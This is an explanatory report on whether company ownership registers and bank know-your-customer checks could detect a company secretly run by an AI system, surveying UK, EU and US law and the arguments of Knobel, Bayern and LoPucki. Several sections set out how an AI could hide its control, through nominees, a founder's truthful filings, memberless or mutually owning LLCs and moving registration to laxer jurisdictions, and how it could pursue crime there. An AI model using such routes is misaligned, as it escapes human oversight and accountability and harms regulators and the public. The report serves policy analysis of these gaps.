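# Whether ownership and know-your-customer rules could detect a company controlled by an AI system

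## What ownership registers and bank checks look for

A beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company, regardless of who the records list as its shareholder. The term exists because a company is itself a legal person, which can hold a bank account, own a building and sign contracts while the people behind it can stay hidden. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, bases its definition on the human at the end of the ownership chain. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group on tax and financial secrecy, considers tracing these people a crucial tool against tax abuse, corruption and money laundering.

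Ownership registers and know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the main tools for tracing who is behind a company. An ownership register is a government record of companies' beneficial owners, open either to the public or only to authorities. KYC checks are how a bank or other regulated firm establishes who its customer is and who is behind it. Both are based on the assumption that a search carried far enough will lead to a person.

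AI systems can now do much of the work of running a business, which puts the assumption in doubt. A hidden AI controller is an AI system that decides what a company does, with no human directing it, and whose role nobody discloses. The term is narrower than "AI-run company", which covers any company whose operations AI carries out, openly or not, even if a human remains in charge. People disagree about whether registers and bank checks would reveal a hidden AI controller. Some think a rule requiring a verified human would stop or expose such a system. Others expect an AI to stay hidden behind companies, as many human owners already do. A third group proposes identifying AI agents directly and giving AI-run companies their own legal form. All three positions depend on what the existing checks examine.

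### One company's path through the checks

Companies House, the UK registrar, will not incorporate a company until its directors have verified their identities. This rule took effect on 18 November 2025 (Companies House, *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy*, 2026). Geary (2026), in *Millions of directors still unverified*, describes two ways to verify. A director can use GOV.UK One Login, a free government service, either through an app with a biometric passport or in person at a post office. Or the director can go to an authorised corporate service provider. Corporate service providers form companies for clients and often supply addresses, directors or introductions to banks, and the authorised ones may verify clients' identities themselves. Both routes compare a person with an identity document. The director then receives a personal code to use in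 the company's filings.

A British company must tell the registrar who its "persons with significant control" (beneficial owners) are, and each of them must verify their identity within 14 days of incorporation. The registrar can check a named individual against an identity document, but it has no comparable document to show that this individual controls the company. That claim comes from the company itself. In the EU, the company is also responsible for finding out who its owners are. It must keep the information up to date and submit it to a central register with a description of the ownership structure.

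The company now needs a bank account. *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), a rule from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, gives US banks four tasks, and banks elsewhere do much the same. The bank must identify the customer and verify that identity, do the same for the beneficial owners, learn what the business is for so that it can draw up a risk profile, and keep monitoring the account. For the first two tasks, the bank relies on identity documents and what the customer tells it, and an EU bank can also consult the central register. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation treats the company's own records, the bank's file and the register as three separate sources, and cross-checks between them are meant to keep each one accurate. These checks should catch a company that gives different names to different offices, but they are much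 weaker against one that gives everyone the same false information, because all three sources rest largely on what the company says about itself.

Once an account is open, the bank begins transaction monitoring, a continuing search of the customer's payments for patterns that suggest crime. It compares the payments with its own risk profile of the customer. A furniture importer departs from its profile if it starts passing large sums straight through to an unrelated firm abroad. Buying and selling furniture fits the profile, whether a person or an AI system places the orders.

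Under the EU regulation, a bank must repeat its checks when it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, when it doubts the identification data it holds, or when it doubts that the person it is dealing with is the customer or someone authorized to act for the customer. The last trigger comes closest to the case of software operating an account, but it concerns authority to act, which a bank could confirm without learning who makes the company's decisions.

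If the bank finds something it cannot explain, it sends a suspicious activity report to the national financial intelligence unit, which in the US is FinCEN. Analysts there can compare the report with other reports and with any ownership data they hold. The EU regulation describes the relevant suspicion as being that funds are the proceeds of crime or are linked to terrorist financing. The lack of a human decision-maker at a company would not by itself meet that description.

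### The tests of beneficial ownership

The most familiar test is an ownership threshold, commonly 25%. In the UK the threshold is more than 25% of the shares or voting rights, as Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains. The EU regulation sets it at 25% or more, and counts not only shares and votes but also rights to a share of the profits or of what remains on liquidation.

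When people own companies through other companies, the EU rule is to multiply the holdings along each chain and add up the results. Someone who owns 40% of a holding company that owns 40% of the trading company has an indirect stake of 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If they also own 10% directly, their total is 26%, which is above the threshold for beneficial ownership. A different rule applies when a link in the chain amounts to control, which for shareholdings means 50% plus one share. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 30% of the trading company has an indirect stake of only 18%, but still counts as a beneficial owner because they control a company whose own stake is above the threshold.

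The other test is control by other means. The regulation defines control as being able to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions within the company. Examples include the right to appoint or remove most of the board, veto rights attached to a share, and the power to decide how the company distributes profits or moves assets. Family ties, informal agreements and nominee arrangements can also count. In a nominee arrangement, a real person appears in the records as owner or director while someone else makes the decisions. The British guidance gives the example of a relative who no longer runs the family firm but still approves its major financial decisions.

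The EU's legislators insisted that banks and companies apply the two tests in parallel. Even after finding a 30% shareholder, they must still check whether someone with no shares is giving the orders. In practice, checks seem to be laxer. According to FinTech Global's *How agentic AI solves EU's new opacity assessment rule*, most regulated firms default to the ownership threshold and name the senior managers if nobody reaches it. The article draws on a white paper from a company that sells compliance software, so it is better read as an industry impression than as a measurement.

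Under the regulation, a company may report its senior managing officials instead of a beneficial owner if it has exhausted all means of identification and found no shareholder above the threshold and nobody who controls it by other means. Reporting these officials does not make them beneficial owners. The company cannot use this fallback just because the information is hard to get, and it must keep a record of its search.

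With the fallback in place, the procedure always yields a human name. An official or bank clerk who looks only for a completed entry will find one, whether or not a human controls the company. The EU partly guards against this through the companion directive on registers, which the European Union (2024) adopted alongside the regulation. Next to the managers' details, such an entry must include a statement that the company has no beneficial owner or could not determine one, with a justification. Someone could then follow up on that statement. Andres Knobel (2026), who leads the work on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, would go further and treat every company that claims to have no beneficial owner as high-risk. But the statement appears only if the company admits that it did not find an owner, and a company that puts forward a plausible shareholder never reaches the fallback.

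### The law in December 2026

The three largest Western jurisdictions have moved in different directions, and the United States has largely given up on a register of company owners. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and the reporting rule under it took effect in January 2024, covering about 32 million companies. After a series of lawsuits, the Treasury exempted domestic companies on an interim basis in March 2025. FinCEN made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). About 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the US must still report, but they need not name owners who are US persons.

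FinCEN will also delete what domestic companies and US individuals have already filed. It plans to do this only once, and will not delete information on US persons that arrives in filings after 10 February 2027. In the announcement *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the change as cutting red tape without compromising national security. The change leaves US banks with no federal register for checking what a domestic customer says about its owners.

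Banks must still check who owns a company, but the requirement is now lighter. Until this year, a bank had to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners every time the company opened another account. An order of 13 February 2026, which Mayer Brown's *More is Not Always Better* (2026) analyses, requires this only when the company opens its first account with the bank, when the bank knows of facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question, and when the bank's own risk-based procedures require a review. In such a review, the bank may rely on its old information if the customer confirms, orally or in writing, that nothing has changed.

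FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026 to write this relief into the due diligence rule itself, with comments due by 19 January 2027. The same proposal would stop banks from accepting a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner, and would confirm that they may ask about immigration status where other risk factors warrant it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the relief, arguing that collecting the same details again brings little value and much friction. That is probably right for an ordinary customer. But control of a company can change after the first account opens, and a founder who gradually leaves all decisions to an AI system may still truthfully confirm that the list of owners is the same. Banks would therefore have to rely largely on monitoring to notice the change. A separate FinCEN proposal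 of April 2026 on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes keeps ongoing due diligence among the required controls where it applies, according to a FinCEN fact sheet (2026).

Britain, by contrast, has made identity verification compulsory for company directors and controllers. The requirement was phased in for existing directors and controllers over twelve months, and the last deadline for existing directors was 17 November 2026. The next day Companies House announced that around 90% of live companies had complied and that it had verified more than 12 million appointments. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) gives more exact figures from 11 November, when 88.1% of companies were compliant and 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. Salvador also notes that the total of 12.18 million counts appointments,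 so a person with five directorships is counted five times.

That was a late surge, because at the end of June only 55% of directors and 42% of persons with significant control had told Companies House of a verified identity, according to registrar data reported by Geary. The June figures count individuals in each role and the November figures count companies, so they can't be compared directly, and it remains unclear how far the persons with significant control, who matter most here, have caught up. *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that 183,000 of them were in default as of May, a figure Spotlight on Corruption obtained through a freedom of information request. By then the registrar had sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance, on a register of 5.5 million companies.

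Early penalties have been light. On 16 September 2026, the Insolvency Service, the government agency that prosecutes company offences, won its first convictions of directors for failing to verify their identities. Three directors were fined between £80 and £307 before costs (*Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*, Insolvency Service, 2026). Companies House wants every company to be compliant, or on a path to compliance or enforcement, by the end of March 2027, and plans to mark overdue verifications on the public register. The scheme does not yet cover some roles, including companies that serve as directors of other companies.

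The British programme has made the register more accurate. Companies House credits it with more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and the discovery of 14,000 inaccurate addresses for controllers. The register had once listed Darth Vader as a director. The errors found so far mostly concern who somebody is or where they live. Verification gives the registrar good evidence that a named director exists and consented to the check, but very little evidence about whether that person runs the company.

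The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will apply directly to companies and banks in all member states from 10 July 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*. Until then, national laws based on older directives remain in force. The regulation sets common tests of ownership and control, and lets the European Commission lower the ownership threshold for risky kinds of company, generally to 15% or less. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority has also drafted a standard that would require banks to judge whether a customer's corporate structure obscures its ownership without a legitimate economic reason. FinTech Global expects the standard to take effect in the first half of 2027. It would add a check on the structure itself to the existing check on the names in it, but the new check would not expose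 a hidden AI controller that used one plain company with one shareholder.

The EU has meanwhile restricted who can see the data. In 2022 the Court of Justice struck down general public access to beneficial ownership information, and journalists and campaigners now have to show a legitimate interest. The Court upheld this requirement on 21 May 2026 in a case about Italian trust mandates, under which a trustee manages property for somebody else. Its press release, *Anti-money laundering* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), calls such access compatible with the right to privacy. On 3 September the Court applied the same reasoning to lists of shareholders in a Latvian case. The Financial Transparency Coalition's *Public Access to Shareholder Registries in Europe Is Under Threat* (2026) had pointed out the case's importance in June.

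As Knobel summarises it, the Court reasoned that the general public does not need the data because authorities, banks and lawyers are responsible for fighting financial crime. He objects that the authorities are short of staff and that access by legitimate interest has not worked in practice, citing a 2025 Transparency International finding that it was failing in most EU countries. Authorities and banks keep their access under either view. The people who lose access are outsiders who might search a whole register for odd patterns across many companies. In the UK, anyone can still do this for free.

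### What it means for an AI to control a company

None of these laws mentions the possibility that a machine controls a company. In a May 2025 article for the Tax Justice Network, Knobel discussed this possibility and distinguished four situations by who registers the company and who controls it.

| Situation | Who registers the company | Who controls it | Hidden AI controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
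| A person uses AI to invent a false identity | A human, under the false identity | The human | No; the hidden party is a person |
| A person uses AI to automate the forming of companies | AI, on the human's behalf | The human | No, though the result may be an AI-run company |
| A person sets up a company and lets only AI control it | A human or another company | AI | Yes, if nobody discloses the AI's role |
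| AI sets up a company and controls it | AI | AI | Yes, if nobody discloses the AI's role |

Knobel regards the human-controlled situations as variations on old problems. An invented identity serves the same purpose as a nominee, and the question is whether the registry can detect a nominee who does not exist. Automated formation resembles the trade in shelf companies, which people set up in bulk to sell later. He suggests that a country that wants only people to register companies could have its registry use the kind of test websites use to tell humans from bots, though he expects that AI may learn to pass those too.

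Knobel reserves the term "AI control" for systems that act with "substantial autonomy", in ways that even their developers cannot always predict, explain or control. A program that buys gold whenever the price falls below a set figure does not qualify, because the person who set the figure still controls the company, much as the founder of a trust controls it through written instructions. Many real companies will fall between these two cases. An owner might approve the AI's large payments and ignore the small ones, or read a summary once a month. The law does not specify when the human stops being in control.

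If a human sets up a company and hands it over to an AI, the ownership register would not show the AI's control even if everyone told the truth. Knobel argues that a founder who has no technical background and merely pays for the AI's services could not reasonably count as the beneficial owner on grounds of control, because the founder has no actual influence over decisions. He allows that the law might take a "shortcut" and go by ownership alone. Under the EU regulation, ownership is already sufficient, so a founder with all the shares is the beneficial owner. The control test arguably gives the same result, because it requires only the possibility of imposing decisions, and a sole shareholder who can dismiss the board has that possibility even without using it. The register would therefore correctly name the founder, a real and verified person who meets the legal definition.

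Knobel imagines a person asking an open-source AI to make money, and the AI deciding on its own to form and run companies. The person may own no part of them. He compares this with circular ownership, in which two companies own each other and no human appears in the chain. In the circular case, investigators can find a person by asking who manages the bank accounts, signs the contracts and makes the key decisions. When an AI runs the company, the same questions would lead to software, or to somebody who signs on its behalf. Knobel proposes extending the definition of beneficial owner to include any human who benefits financially from the company.

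Under the current definitions, an AI in this position could have what the EU regulation's preamble calls the effective ability to impose one's will on a company's decisions and still not be a beneficial owner, because only a natural person can be one. A human director who took instructions from the AI would not be a formal nominee under the regulation either, because the instructions must come from a natural person or a legal entity. (If the AI gave them through another company, that company might count as the party giving them.) An honest filing would have to state that the company has no beneficial owner and list its senior managers. To avoid the attention this might bring, the AI would have to name someone as the owner, and in the UK both that person and the company's directors would have to pass identity verification.

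## The case that requiring a verified human would stop or expose an AI

Some people expect a hidden AI controller to fail at the point where it must name a real person as owner and get that person and the directors through an identity check. An AI system has no body, birth record, tax history or home address. To get a company and a bank account it would need people, and investigators can question people, prosecute them or persuade them to cooperate. The argument has four premises:

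1. An AI system cannot be a bank customer, company director or beneficial owner in its own name.
2. Every company, and every company bank account, needs at least one named natural person.
3. Identity verification ensures that this person exists and has agreed to the role, so an AI cannot invent one.
4. This person knows who makes the company's decisions, or has good reason to find out, and the authorities can get the answer from them.

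If all four premises hold, a hidden AI controller must either stay out of the formal economy or depend on somebody who can expose it. The argument depends most on premise 4. Without it, the register and the bank's file would still contain a real person's name, but finding that person wouldn't help anyone find the AI.

### Why an AI needs a person

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has made the best-known statement of the first premise. "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet," he wrote of AI agents on X on 9 March 2026, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI agents may soon outnumber humans in payments*. He had given a reason at a Goldman Sachs summit, in a session that Goldman Sachs' *Brian Armstrong* (2025) dates to 16 October 2025. Basu's *Coinbase CEO Says Banking Rules Aren't Built for AI* (2026) reports him saying there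 that all current financial regulations require KYC checks, for which individuals must provide identification. FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026) explains the March post in the same way, and adds that anyone can generate a crypto wallet from a private key without proving an identity. In American Banker's *A Futuristic Fireside Chat on Agentic AI, Crypto and Self-Driving Cars*, Lincoln Murr said more concretely that an AI cannot apply to a bank because it has no Social Security number.

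Armstrong has a commercial interest in this claim. Coinbase had launched wallets for AI agents a month before his post. In Coinbase's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he told investors that agents paying in crypto used USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, 99% of the time, and that Coinbase captures about half of USDC's economic value. He is still right that software cannot become a bank's customer in its own name. But banks also serve companies, and Kennedy's *When AI agents start making payments* (2026) describes the existing rules as designed for both individuals and legal entities. Rentier Digital's blog post *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* (2026) reports that when an AI agent called Manfred obtained a company and an insured bank account in May 2026, its developer signed as the company's legal guarantor.

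The second half of Armstrong's sentence counts against the broadest form of the argument, because an AI that only holds and spends cryptocurrency may never face a check that requires a person. The argument therefore covers registered companies, bank accounts and whatever an AI can reach only through them.

Under the FATF standard, using a trust instead of a company would not remove the need for people, and would usually give the bank more names to check. *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (Knobel, 2026) explains that for a company, the bank can fall back on identifying a senior manager. For a trust, it must identify the person who put in the assets, the trustees, any protector who oversees them, the beneficiaries and anyone else with effective control.

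### What verification and linking are supposed to achieve

Open Ownership's *Predictions and facts* applies this reasoning to ownership registers, which the organisation helps governments design and build. Open Ownership expects advances in AI to make reliable information about the people behind companies more important. It wants the law to keep defining beneficial owners strictly as natural persons, and suggests that countries may need to keep companies "anchored in the real world" by verifying that their directors and beneficial owners are human. It mainly advises registrars to make sure that existing verification and enforcement are sound, and that registrars have the capacity to watch for unusual patterns in company activity.

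Open Ownership also acknowledges that generative AI makes forged documents easier to produce and might defeat facial recognition. As one remedy, it suggests checking documents in person, perhaps through outside agents, although this costs more than a digital check. It knew of no AI that owned and controlled a company without human involvement, so its advice is a precaution.

Companies House also expects to benefit from linking each verified person to all their companies. A director uses the same personal code for every role, so the registrar can see those roles together. Without a shared identifier, a reader can't tell whether "Miranda Evans" in one filing is the same woman as "Miranda A. Evans" in another, an example from Open Ownership. *Beneficial Ownership Verification* (Knobel, 2021) lists what unverified registration had let through: 500 ways of writing "British", more than 400 circular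 ownership structures, and beneficial owners with over 100 companies each, whom Knobel labels nominees.

When verification became compulsory, Companies House (2025) predicted that linking directorships would help it identify criminal networks, and that it would know "who is really behind a company". These predictions are most plausible for an AI that runs many companies through a few people, because the register would then show one person holding an unusual number of directorships. A single AI-run company with one director would look like millions of other small companies on the register.

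### Knobel's minimum-human requirement

Knobel proposes a stricter rule in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), a column for specialists in financial crime. Every company or other business or service, including one that trades through an online platform, would need at least one accountable human. This person would prove their identity face to face, for instance at a police station or a bank, when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. A country could also require the person to live there, which would make enforcement easier. A licensed professional could confirm that a human is present, and would have a reason to be careful because they could lose their licence. Knobel would suspend remote company formation until people can reliably tell real video from generated video.

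Repeating the human verification is meant to stop an AI from buying a shelf company that a human had properly formed. Knobel adds that the rule would also help with circular ownership, a problem much older than AI, because the companies would still have to identify a verified human.

Knobel's main reason for requiring a human is deterrence. The threat of prison deters people, but he sees no penalty, however severe, that would deter an AI agent. He also worries that an AI could create hundreds of companies with limited liability and leave nobody responsible for their debts. Under his rule, a court would always have somebody to hold responsible, even if that person had only given an AI a vague instruction to make money.

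The British scheme has some of these elements but does not require a visit in person. EU countries could not require one in every case without changing EU law, because, as Knobel points out, a directive requires them to allow remote incorporation for at least private limited companies. Knobel expects little extra red tape if the accountable person lives in the country. That expectation is fair for a local shopkeeper, but less so for a foreign founder who would have to find a resident to take on the liability.

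The proposal also has a gap, because it requires a new check only when ownership changes. A founder could keep every share, hand all decisions to an AI, and never have to return to the police station. The founder would remain liable, however, and in this situation the rule could work only through that liability.

### Preventing, revealing and slowing

People who favour requiring a verified human often don't separate three claims that need different evidence: that the rule prevents an AI from controlling a company, that it reveals the AI's control, and that it slows the AI down and makes it depend on people.

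The claim that requiring a verified human would stop an AI is the hardest to defend. Armstrong's remark amounts to this claim about bank accounts, and it is right about an AI that has no human help and cannot pass off an invented person as real. Whether current identity checks would catch an invented person would need to be tested. But one willing person is enough to defeat the rule. Knobel concedes that an AI could remotely hire a nominee to form a company in person, and replies that at least one human would then be involved, "even if only nominally". The rule also would not stop a founder who passes every check honestly and then lets an AI run the business.

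The rule would reveal an AI only if someone asked the verified person who or what makes the company's decisions, and that person knew the answer and told the truth. Companies House says it will know who is really behind a company, but an identity check alone cannot establish that. A verified name helps after something has gone wrong, because it gives investigators someone to question. They still need a reason to suspect the company, and an AI-run company that pays its suppliers and files its accounts on time may never give them one.

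It takes much less to show that the requirement would slow an AI. Knobel notes that a founder can incorporate in Estonia online in under two hours. If each formation required a visit by an accountable human, an AI that wanted a hundred companies would need a hundred appointments. It could send one person to all of them, but linking the companies' records would then show the same name behind all of them. Or it could use a hundred people, any of whom might quit or talk. Suppose each has a 2% chance of exposing the arrangement in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, compared with 2% for one company and one person.

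The 2% is only an illustration, and the real figure depends on how reliable nominees are. One person's disclosure might also expose only one of the hundred companies. But the calculation shows why a rule that does little against a single hidden AI-run company could still limit how far an AI can expand. This effect does not require nominees to be rare or especially honest, so the claim that the rule would slow an AI is the best supported of the three. It is also the closest to Knobel's argument, since his main aim is to keep a liable human attached to every company.

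### Whether the verified person is the one who decides

The main objection to this argument is that verifying someone's identity does not establish that they run the company. In September 2025 Companies House described the identity check as "designed solely to prove that people are who they say they are". Open Ownership distinguishes a declared beneficial owner's identity from their status as a beneficial owner, and calls for more robust verification of both. Checking that status is much harder. In *Beneficial ownership definitions*, Knobel criticises an "ownership bias" in the law, because most definitions rely on shareholdings or voting rights. A hidden AI controller would need neither.

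Making the check stricter does not answer this objection. A police officer can confirm that a woman matches her passport, and a lawyer can certify that she is human, but neither learns who will choose the company's suppliers or approve its payments. She may believe that she is working for a human client she has never met.

Supporters can reply that a person who is liable for a company has reason to find out who runs it. The accountable human would then identify the decision-maker, so the authorities would not need to do so at registration. How well this works depends on the size of the liability and the chance of enforcement. Suppose a company offers someone £1,000 a year to be its accountable human. If they see a 1% chance of having to pay £50,000, their expected loss is £500, and they profit even if they don't investigate. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is £2,500, and they would do better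 to refuse or investigate. The fines in the first British convictions are far below £50,000, though they were for failing to verify, which is much less serious than fronting for someone else.

Limited liability weakens the reply under present law, since shareholders normally risk only what they invested. Knobel notes that directors and beneficial owners may have to answer for a company's debts if they acted illegally, but someone who never knew what the AI was doing may not have acted illegally. In his earlier article for the Tax Justice Network, he suggested rethinking limited liability so that at least one human, such as a person who benefits financially, could be liable for harm caused by an AI-controlled company. Without such a change, the minimum-human requirement would not give the accountable person a strong reason to investigate. A licensed professional already has such a reason,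 but under Knobel's proposal the professional only confirms that a human is present. The safeguard would be stronger if the professional also had to ask who gives that human instructions.

Liability would probably have its greatest effect on founders who hand their companies over to an AI. They already know that the AI makes the decisions. If they could lose their savings over a contract it signed, they would have good reason to read the contracts, set spending limits and keep the power to veto its decisions. They would then regain some control, and the company might no longer have a hidden AI controller.

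Liability can discourage hired directors from disclosing what they know. A director who discovers that an AI is running the company, and that it has broken the law, may incriminate themselves by reporting it, and might prefer to resign quietly. Authorities could encourage reporting by offering leniency to people who come forward, as competition regulators do for cartel members who confess. Neither Knobel nor Open Ownership includes such an offer in their proposals on AI.

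## The case that an AI could hide as human owners already do

A man who wants to own a company in secret can put his cousin's name down as its shareholder and director. Her passport is genuine, and she gives the same account of who owns the company to the registrar and the bank. They can confirm everything on paper without finding out that she does whatever he tells her. If an AI system sent her the instructions instead, their records would look the same.

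Registers and bank checks establish whether a named person exists and whether the documents agree with each other, but not whose decisions the company carries out. Whatever hides a human controller from these checks should therefore also hide an AI. The EU's control test does cover who gives the orders, but the company normally has to supply that information.

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, makes much the same argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He points out that a company's human agents can open its accounts, meet its customers and appear for it in court, so a company controlled by an algorithm might be "virtually indistinguishable" from any other. He also argues that a company would suit an AI better than an invented human identity, because an invented person always risks discovery and business partners eventually expect to meet them. Companies change staff anyway, so a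 company can send a different representative each time. LoPucki cites field experiments on shell companies and expects neither criminals nor algorithms to have trouble finding a firm that will form one for them. Knobel goes further in ACAMS Today, suggesting that companies without humans may already exist, with nobody checking.

But the authorities do catch some hidden human owners. If they find three in ten of them, and an AI could hide only as well as they do, the authorities would find about three in ten hidden AI controllers too. The argument also assumes that an AI could do what the man did, which was to find a suitable cousin, instruct her and keep her quiet, and we can't tell whether it could just by reading the law.

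### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, laid most of the legal groundwork. He wanted to show that software could lawfully control a company, and concealment was a side issue. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from the fact that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank. For example, a program could run a network of vending machines and pay people to install and restock them. The legal form Bayern found for such a program was the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners, called "members", set most of its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement.

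*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) breaks the idea into four steps. First, a founder forms an LLC and is its only member. Second, the LLC adopts an operating agreement under which it will act as a particular software system determines. Third, the founder transfers the software and the machines it runs on to the LLC. Fourth, the founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members. The software never becomes a legal person but acts through the LLC, which already is one.

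The operating agreement relies on an ordinary feature of contracts, which is that their terms can depend on outside facts. A lease, for example, can raise the rent each year by the rate of inflation. Bayern extended this idea in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), arguing that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any discernible state of an algorithm. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), he concluded that software could then use the LLC to enter contracts, own property, sue and be sued.

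The founder's withdrawal is the contested step. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The act lists the rules an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. Bayern concludes that a founder can use the agreement to override this rule and leave the LLC without members indefinitely. His argument requires only one state to accept this reading, because American states leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that chartered it.

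Bayern also offers two alternatives in case courts insist on members. Two LLCs could each be the other's only member. Or an LLC could have human members who are powerless in practice, such as 1,000 strangers, 990 of whom would have to agree before anything changed.

### How far Scherer's objection succeeds

In a series of blog posts and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not let an LLC carry on after its last member had left. According to Bayern, Scherer relies mainly on definitions. New York law defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so an organisation of no persons would cease to be an LLC. The same statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer takes as a sign that legislators expected humans to be in charge. He also argues that judges would find a company without humans absurd and would refuse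 to read a statute as permitting one.

Bayern replies that New York's definition does not apply where the context requires otherwise, and that another section of the same statute provides for LLCs with no members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default limit on how long it can remain without them. As for the pronouns, companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. Bayern also doubts that a judge would want to undo an LLC's existence after it had bought a house or served thousands of customers, since it is unclear who would have been wronged.

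Bayern's argument about definitions is stronger, because a state that provides for LLCs without members can hardly exclude them by definition. But some of the provisions he cites exist for shelf companies, and legislators may never have meant an LLC to go without members permanently. Even LoPucki, who agrees that algorithms can control companies, calls Bayern's reading of the New York and uniform statutes questionable. A founder who left an LLC with no members would therefore be taking a legal risk. Scherer's objection is much weaker against the pair of LLCs that own each other, which LoPucki thinks would work. Bayern reads one of Scherer's posts as accepting that determined people could still get the same result in practice.

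In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern, Burri and colleagues also examined variants of the idea under German, Swiss and UK law. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have since banned legal personhood for AI, but this will probably have little immediate effect because AI systems have no legal rights to lose. The bans may also not cover Bayern's method, in which the LLC holds all the rights.

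The dispute between Bayern and Scherer matters less for a hidden AI controller than it might seem. An LLC with no members would have nobody to name when a bank asked for its beneficial owners. Two LLCs that owned each other would form a circular structure, which registrars already recognize as a warning sign. An AI would attract less attention by using an ordinary company with an ordinary named owner, and no court would need to approve the arrangement. But as Bayern himself points out, a founder who stays on as the only member can rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the money. It would therefore be hard for an AI to be both legally secure and inconspicuous.

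### LoPucki's four features of company law

LoPucki took Bayern's idea as a warning. He calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if an algorithm makes its decisions without human participation, and he argues that four features of company law make such entities hard to stop.

One claim is that an algorithm can lawfully have sole control of most types of company in most countries. Bayern had thought this impossible for corporations, because they need a board of human directors. LoPucki tested this by forming a Delaware corporation whose charter gave it no board and made an LLC its manager, and Delaware accepted the filing. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* takes the more conventional view that corporate managers must be natural persons, while other types of firm may have legal persons as managers. LoPucki's experiment shows what a registrar will accept, and a court would apply a stricter test.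 Registration may still be enough for an AI that can stay out of court.

Companies can also change which law governs them by moving their registration, without moving their business. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the US and found that six allowed companies to move both in and out by at least one route. The other two, China and Japan, allowed neither. A ban in one country might therefore just lead AI-run companies to register in another.

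LoPucki's third feature is that governments, especially in the US, cannot tell who controls the companies they charter. Delaware let him file his corporation's annual report for 2016 without naming a director, and still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017.

The last is competition between governments for the fees that companies pay. In the mid-2000s, these fees made up more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A government that asks companies awkward questions loses them to one that doesn't. Companies can move so easily that LoPucki considers it virtually impossible for any single government to regulate algorithmic control.

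The law has moved in both directions since LoPucki wrote in 2018. He thought a federal ownership register had little chance, and cited an estimate that an earlier version of the bill had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act less than three years later, but domestic companies have since been exempted, which leaves them in nearly the same position as in 2018. Britain has made its own register stricter without waiting for other countries. A British company now needs directors whose identities have been verified, so LoPucki's third feature is weaker there, at least with respect to who is named as a director. His second and fourth still apply, because a company from a laxer jurisdiction can do business in Britain.

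### A form with no place for an AI

LoPucki thought ownership disclosure was probably the best available way to detect algorithmic entities. Each entity would have to either admit that an algorithm controlled it or falsely name a human, and investigators could then check whether the named human plausibly controlled it.

A founder who wanted to declare that an AI ran the company could not do so on the ownership forms, because only a natural person can be a beneficial owner. The nearest option is the fallback of listing senior managers. Similarly, Knobel notes that the British form for setting up a company asks for the name and address of every initial shareholder, and that an AI agent has no official way to acquire either.

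An AI may not need anyone to file a false statement either. LoPucki has in mind a company that its founder has abandoned, but a founder who keeps all the shares is still the legal beneficial owner and can truthfully say so. When a human hides behind a cousin, someone has to file a false statement, which investigators can later expose and prosecutors can charge as a crime. The founder's truthful filing gives them nothing to expose or charge, so the AI is better hidden than a human owner would be.

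### Crime and the lack of deterrence

LoPucki claims that algorithmic entities would "prosper first and most" in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, because that is where they would have a comparative advantage. He reasons that an honest shop has similar costs whether a person or an algorithm runs it, but one of the biggest drawbacks of running a criminal business is the risk of prison, which an algorithm does not face.

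Bayern saw few drawbacks in letting software control companies, because software with one willing human collaborator can already do the same things. LoPucki answers that a company without such a collaborator would be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy. He argues that there are things almost any human boss won't do, whereas an algorithm will have no sympathy for its victims unless someone has programmed it in. This was a natural assumption in 2018 but is less safe now, since developers train AI systems to refuse many kinds of crime. The training is imperfect, and people can remove it from models they run themselves, so LoPucki's claim may hold for some systems but not others.

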